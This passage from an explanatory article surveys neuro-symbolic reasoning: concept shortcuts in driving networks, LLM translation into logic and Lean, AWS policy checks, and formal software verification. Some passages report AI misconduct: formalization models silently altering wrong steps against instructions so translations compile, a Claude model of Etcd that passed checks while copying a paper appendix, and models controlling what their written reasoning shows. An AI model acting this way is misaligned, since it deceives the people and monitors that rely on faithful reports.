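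Another remedy is to train the same concepts on a second task. Adding emergency calls to the driving data cut the shortcuts from 26 to 3, but it required collecting and labeling the new trips. The second task has to be chosen carefully. Marconato and colleagues give an example with two training pairs, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 gets every sum and product right, so labels for both don't leave only the correct reading, contrary to the paper's conclusion. Adding the pairs 4 with 4 and 3 with 3 would rule out the swaps.

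Ensembles need no concept labels. BEARS, the best-known method, trains several extractors that all fit the decisions but are encouraged to use different concepts. For example, one extractor might label pedestrians as red lights, while another labels red lights as pedestrians. BEARS averages their predictions, so its confidence is high where the extractors agree and low where they disagree. Marconato and colleagues say that five to ten extractors are enough.

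In the comparison by van Krieken and colleagues, BEARS cut DeepProbLog's calibration error from 81 to 29 points on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 39 to 16 on BDD-OIA. It hardly changed concept accuracy on MNIST-EvenOdd, but it raised the BDD-OIA concept score from 10.4 to 19.3, slightly above the diffusion model's 18.5. An engineer can also use the model's uncertainty to choose which images to label first, which reduces the work of labeling concepts.

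In their overview, Marconato and colleagues report that every method tested on the realistic BDD-OIA dataset, including labeling the concepts, left some shortcuts in place.

### Tests that go beyond the trace

A trace names each concept but gives no evidence that what the network learned matches what people mean by the name. An auditor therefore has to test the concepts separately, and can begin before training. The program countrss, which comes with rsbench, translates a task into a logical formula and estimates how many shortcuts the task allows. The estimate assumes that the network processes each object separately, so a low count offers little assurance about a network that processes the whole image at once.

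After training, the auditor should compare the concepts the network reports with hand labels on a set of images, including combinations that are rare on the road. A pedestrian at a green light is more informative than one at a red light, because the shortcut in the driving example makes the network report "red light" in both cases, which is wrong only when the light is green. If the network misreads 5% of such scenes, a random sample of only 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. The auditor should also record which concept the network reports instead, because concept collapse, a common measure, detects when a network merges several concepts into one but misses a complete swap of two concepts.

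Changing the rules can expose a shortcut even without concept labels. The auditor could replay recorded images with the siren switched on and compare the network's decisions with what an ambulance driver should do. The faulty network would make the wrong decision on the first image with a pedestrian. The auditor could also edit only the pedestrian out of an image and check which concept changes.

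If concept labels are unavailable, the auditor can have the network trained several times from different starting points and compare the concepts. In the experiment with swapped digits, 11 of 20 runs learned the shortcut. At that rate, five new runs would all agree only about 7% of the time, so comparing them would probably reveal the problem. Agreement is weaker evidence, because training may favor the same shortcut every time.

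## Language models that hand their reasoning to exact solvers and proof checkers

In the driving example, people wrote the rules and a network supplied the facts. A large language model can write both. Many systems now use one to translate between ordinary language and an exact reasoner, in three steps:

1. The language model translates the question, along with the rules and facts it depends on, into a formal language (formalization).
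2. A solver or proof checker works on the formal statements exactly, without the language model.
3. The language model translates the result back into ordinary language.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, credit this design to Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM, three systems from 2023. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, identify a 2017 forerunner that turned word problems into logic programs. They see the design as a way to counter language models' tendency to make things up. It does so only after the model has written the premises, because the solver accepts whatever premises it is given.

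### A rule with "unless"

Suppose a driving manual contains the sentence "The car has to stop at a red light unless there is an emergency." This makes a red light a reason to stop, except in an emergency, but it doesn't rule out other reasons, such as a pedestrian on the crossing. The table shows three formulas that a language model might write for this sentence, and what a solver can derive from each. The solver doesn't use the closed-world assumption, so it can find that a formula doesn't determine whether the car has to stop.

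| Formula | Red light, no emergency | Red light and emergency |
|---|---|---|
| If there is a red light and no emergency, the car has to stop | Has to stop | Open |
| If there is a red light, the car has to stop exactly when there is no emergency | Has to stop | Does not have to stop |
| If there is a red light and an emergency, the car does not have to stop | Open | Does not have to stop |

The formula in the top row is R1, the correct translation. Suppose the model writes the "exactly when" formula instead, and an operator asks whether an ambulance on call has to stop at a red light. The solver derives that it doesn't, and every step of the derivation is valid. The language model then outputs an answer to the operator that the ambulance may go, even if someone is on the crossing.

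Tests on ordinary trips wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the "exactly when" formula and R1 agree whenever there is no emergency. Adding the rule "stop for a pedestrian" could reveal it. For an ambulance that faces both a red light and a pedestrian, this rule contradicts the "exactly when" formula, and a solver can report the contradiction. But a solver can't check whether a formula matches the English sentence, because it can only compare formulas with one another.

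### Accuracy with and without a solver

Li and colleagues compared language models working alone with the same models paired with a solver. One test has 240 legal questions that require chaining two to four rules, and in some of them a link is missing, so the conclusion doesn't follow. On multi-step tests in law and mathematics, the solver raised accuracy by up to 35 percentage points over models that reasoned in writing or looked up relevant passages. Most of the gain came from running the solver on a single translation.

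These tests suit a solver well because a derivation can't skip over a missing link the way fluent text easily can. The mathematical tests also used dependency networks recorded from existing proofs, so the system didn't have to find its own proof.

CPUNeSy lets the language model state basic facts from the source text, but not anything that should follow from a rule. In the driving example, the model could write "red light" but not "stop". The system also translates each question twice and withholds its answer if the two translations lead to different results. On a set of questions about contracts, rechecking the facts against the source removed a quarter of the wrong answers that one model had given twice.

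Repeating a translation and voting on the results corrects only random errors. If a model misreads "unless" in the same way every time, ten translations will all give the same wrong formula. Li and colleagues prove a bound on how much voting can help, under idealized assumptions. If the model consistently misreads 5% of the questions, the system will still answer about 5% wrongly, however many translations it votes on.

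Withholding answers can also lower overall accuracy. On a test of medical calculations, Li and colleagues had the same language model answer the withheld questions without a solver. Overall accuracy rose by 13.9 points for one model and 4.9 for another, so the models alone could answer many of the withheld questions.

### How often the translation is wrong

Software can detect a formal statement that breaks the grammar of its language, but not a grammatical one with the wrong meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of earlier studies, reports that translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, were grammatical 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. Translations into temporal logic, which expresses rules about the order of events, had the right meaning in 44.4% to 86.1% of cases, depending on how the system dealt with ambiguous wording.

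The choice of formal language matters too. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), the model gemma4-31b had an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1 when it wrote its formulas with CPMpy, a Python library for constraints, and 0.72 when it wrote them in DIMACS, a format that encodes each condition as a list of numbers. The solver's reasoning is exact in both cases.

The most detailed measurements concern Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs for a computer to check. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had language models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. A translation compiles if Lean accepts it as well formed. It counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models scored its match to the original at least 9 out of 10. This test agreed with the majority of human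 reviewers in 54 of the 59 cases they checked.

| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search, a drafting model and Lean's error messages | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two newer models, but this makes little difference to the comparison. A model that keeps editing a statement until Lean reports no errors can end up with a different theorem. Access to Lean's error messages raised GPT-5.2's compilation rate by 49 points on average, but 22 of those points came from statements that failed the test of meaning.

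One such textbook statement, about groups of matrices, is that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Only some matrices have inverses, but Lean's mathematical library assigns one to every matrix, using the zero matrix where no true inverse exists. The translation therefore compiles but is false, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition without containing the identity.

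The newer models seem to make far fewer mistakes of this kind. Two language models reviewed their 54 rejected statements, classified only 4 as translation errors, and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it partly assessed its own work, and nobody reviewed the statements the judge had accepted. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training.

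A judge's rejections become less reliable as translators improve. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of faithful translations and 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, 8% of the rejections are correct. A high rejection rate for a strong model may therefore reflect mostly the judge's errors.

### Translations that repair a mistake

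A system that checks arguments must translate a false step into a false statement. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12,784 correct steps from mathematical solutions. They made a wrong version of each step, had eight systems translate both versions into Lean, and ran an automatic prover on the translations. If the prover can prove the translation of a wrong step, the translation must have changed the step's meaning.

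One altered step claims that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina, a model trained specifically for formalization, translated the step into Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 51. When the step gave the correct value, 45, Kimina correctly made x a real number.

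All four specialized systems often "silently corrected" wrong steps in this way, and the one that translated correct steps best was among those that did it most. Cornish and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of training models to write provable statements. Four general-purpose models did it much less. The test cannot detect every change of meaning, since a system would pass if it translated every correct step as 0 = 0 and every wrong one as 0 = 1.

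*LeanSide* (2026) found the same pattern in proofs written by students. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so translation errors were about eleven times as common in the incorrect steps, where a checker's accuracy matters most. In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix, which left two matrices that could not be multiplied. Lean rejected the translation, and the system then fixed the student's mistake to make the translation compile, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

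### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a version of the pipeline that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policies. Its design has three stages:

1. A language model turns the policy into formal rules, and people can help to correct them. *VERAFI* (2025) explains that each rule appears both in ordinary language and in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers.
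2. When the chatbot gives an answer, the service translates it into logic several times and checks whether the translations are equivalent.
3. A solver determines whether the answer is valid under the policy's rules.

Amazon's paper on the service, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, reports over 99% soundness, meaning that the service almost never declares an invalid statement valid. This rate doesn't measure how many valid statements the service confirms. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers are valid, and a checker confirms 100 of these and 2 of the invalid ones. It has wrongly confirmed only 0.4% of the invalid answers but failed to confirm 400 valid ones. Requiring several translations to agree tends to reduce false confirmations but leave more answers unconfirmed.

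The product announcement, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), instead advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", which is a different quantity and a best case. Neither figure guarantees that the rules express what the company meant. If the first stage mistranslated "unless" in a refund policy, repeated translations of the chatbot's answers would not expose the error.

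The service also isn't a hard constraint. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, it returns findings and feedback but doesn't block an answer, which leaves the final decision to the customer's own software. Ambiguous translations are common enough that AWS has built a tool for customers who often get them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes how the tool rewrites the descriptions of a policy's variables. For example, a variable called "employee" is ambiguous until someone specifies whether it includes contractors.

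Another safeguard is to translate both ways. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a formula back into English, formalize that English, and use a solver to check that the two formulas are equivalent. They tested the method on two Texas legal codes. A disagreement helps locate the faulty step, but agreement is weaker evidence that the formula is faithful to the original text. The "exactly when" formula could come back as "at a red light, the car has to stop exactly when there is no emergency", and formalizing that sentence could easily produce the same formula again. A person who compared the sentence with the manual would be more likely to notice the error.

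### Why a Lean proof needs no trust in its author

A computer can check a proof of a formally stated theorem without any judgment about meaning. Suppose a language model has to prove in Lean that if a > b and b > c, then a > c. The formal statement names the two assumptions p and q. The proof can be one library theorem, that "greater than" is transitive, applied to p and q.

Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, then checks the proof. The theorem needs two inequalities that share a middle number. Here p is the inequality a > b and q is b > c, so they share b, and the theorem gives the required a > c. If the model had supplied q twice, the middle numbers wouldn't match and the kernel would reject the proof. Longer proofs use more convenient commands, but Lean expands these into elementary steps of the same kind before the kernel checks them.

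The kernel's check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses for language models, because a checker rejects any nonsense they produce and the model can try again. *Position* contrasts this with using another language model as the judge, which only makes a correct proof more probable. Readers must still trust the kernel, the computer it runs on and the axioms. Lean also lets users add axioms or mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", so a reader should use Lean's command for listing everything a theorem assumes.

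Proof checkers allow people to rely on proofs that nobody could read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which the language model Claude wrote in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof has 129 pages, and mathematicians needed months to verify it.

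Language models have since proved new results. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs have Lean versions. On December 4, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. GeekRadar (2026) reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that the main result has a Lean proof.

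### What a reader still has to check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. A reader still has to check that this statement, along with every definition it uses, expresses the intended theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a standard theorem of calculus, that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (For real numbers, an interval that includes both endpoints is compact.) Lean accepts all three of these versions as well formed:

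- **Faithful:** if the set isn't empty, it contains a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every point y in the set.
- **Missing condition:** the same statement without the requirement that the set isn't empty. This is false, because an empty set contains no point x.
- **Reversed order:** for every point y in the set, there is a point x in the set such that f(y) ≤ f(x). This is trivially true, because x can be y itself.

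The missing condition would probably be noticed, since no prover could prove the statement without it. The reversed order is more dangerous because a model could easily prove the resulting statement, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is quick to check. It should say that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The word "positive" matters, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. The two newer results depend on more elaborate definitions. VP ≠ VNP concerns the permanent, which is calculated from a table of numbers and differs from the determinant only in its plus and minus signs. In arithmetic modulo 2, where plus and minus are the same, the two are equal and the permanent is easy to compute, so the reader has to check which kind of numbers the statement covers.

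Disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture requires a smooth space that is continuously but not smoothly equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere. If the formal statement omitted the continuous equivalence, a four-dimensional doughnut would satisfy it, and the theorem would not disprove the conjecture. Checking for such omissions takes a specialist but is far less work than checking the proofs.

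### Proofs about software

Software companies can use the same method to prove that a program has a particular property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. It also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Each proof covers one property under stated limits, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists:

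| | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|
| Property | The program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check |
| Code | 239 test programs that call the 123 libraries |
| Inputs | Smaller than 64 megabytes |
| Environment | A mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system |

Within these limits, the guarantee applies to every possible input. But the theorem would still be true if an image-decoding library turned every picture upside down. The guarantee also doesn't apply to functions that the test programs never call, or to the x86 processors in most desktop computers.

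A proof about an x86 program needs its own model of the processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what two security companies believe is the first published proof to cover the whole run of an x86 program under Linux. Like Anthropic's proofs, it is about compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions.

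A broader property takes more work to specify. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code. Its proof, which took years of expert work, shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. Tolmach and Klaus's main warning is that when proofs become easy to produce, the specification and the model of the program become the weak points. This also applies to the company they write for, which sells verification.

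In one reported test, Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database. Its model passed every check but essentially copied the appendix of a research paper and had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same series of tests, formal models written by leading language models scored nearly 100% for grammar but only about 46% for matching the code. Anthropic's proofs avoid this kind of mismatch by working with the compiled programs themselves. Where a separate model is unavoidable, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running it and the real program on the same random inputs and comparing the results, which catches some mismatches with little effort.

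### Written reasoning is not a proof

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Nothing checks the steps as the model writes them, though the text may look like a proof trace. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VERICOT*, note that the reasoning can be flawed even when the answer is right. Their system translates each step into logic, identifies the premises it needs, and checks whether it follows from them.

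Checking a model's written argument can show that the argument is valid, but not that the model used it to reach its answer. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. A model could therefore settle on an answer and then write a valid argument for it.

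A Lean proof supports its theorem even if the model found it by a lucky guess. How a system reached its answer matters more when someone wants to know why it refused a loan. If a solver made the decision, its derivation is a true record of the symbolic step. But any reasons the model writes for its choice of formula, like other written reasoning, may not reflect how it made that choice.

### When handing over the reasoning is worthwhile

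Solvers can do things that language models can't do reliably on their own. Marra and colleagues note that some solvers handle problems with millions of variables, and that developers of leading language models already use solvers and proof checkers, both during training and after deployment. Belle and Marcus argue that neuro-symbolic methods are probably necessary for trustworthy reasoning, but not sufficient. However, part of their evidence that language models reason poorly dates from 2022, and current models are far more capable.

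In the Lean translation tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did better in a single attempt than GPT-5.2 did with all its tools. A strong model may therefore not need a solver to find an answer, but a solver or proof checker is still useful for confirming it, especially when the result is new or a mistake would be serious.

That use depends on people agreeing about what the formal statement should be, and they often disagree. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) examined standard test sets for translating sentences into temporal logic and removed 48% of the data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. Its system then correctly translated 96.4% and 100% of the sentences in the two most strictly selected sets, but these results apply to sentences with a clear meaning.

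Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* that even in mathematics, a sentence may depend on definitions several pages earlier or on unwritten conventions. Their benchmark therefore states the context and assumptions behind each translation. A traffic law that requires drivers to take "reasonable care" is harder still to formalize. An engineer could represent it as a speed limit near crossings, and a solver could prove that a car stayed below that limit, but a court could still find that the car had been driven carelessly.
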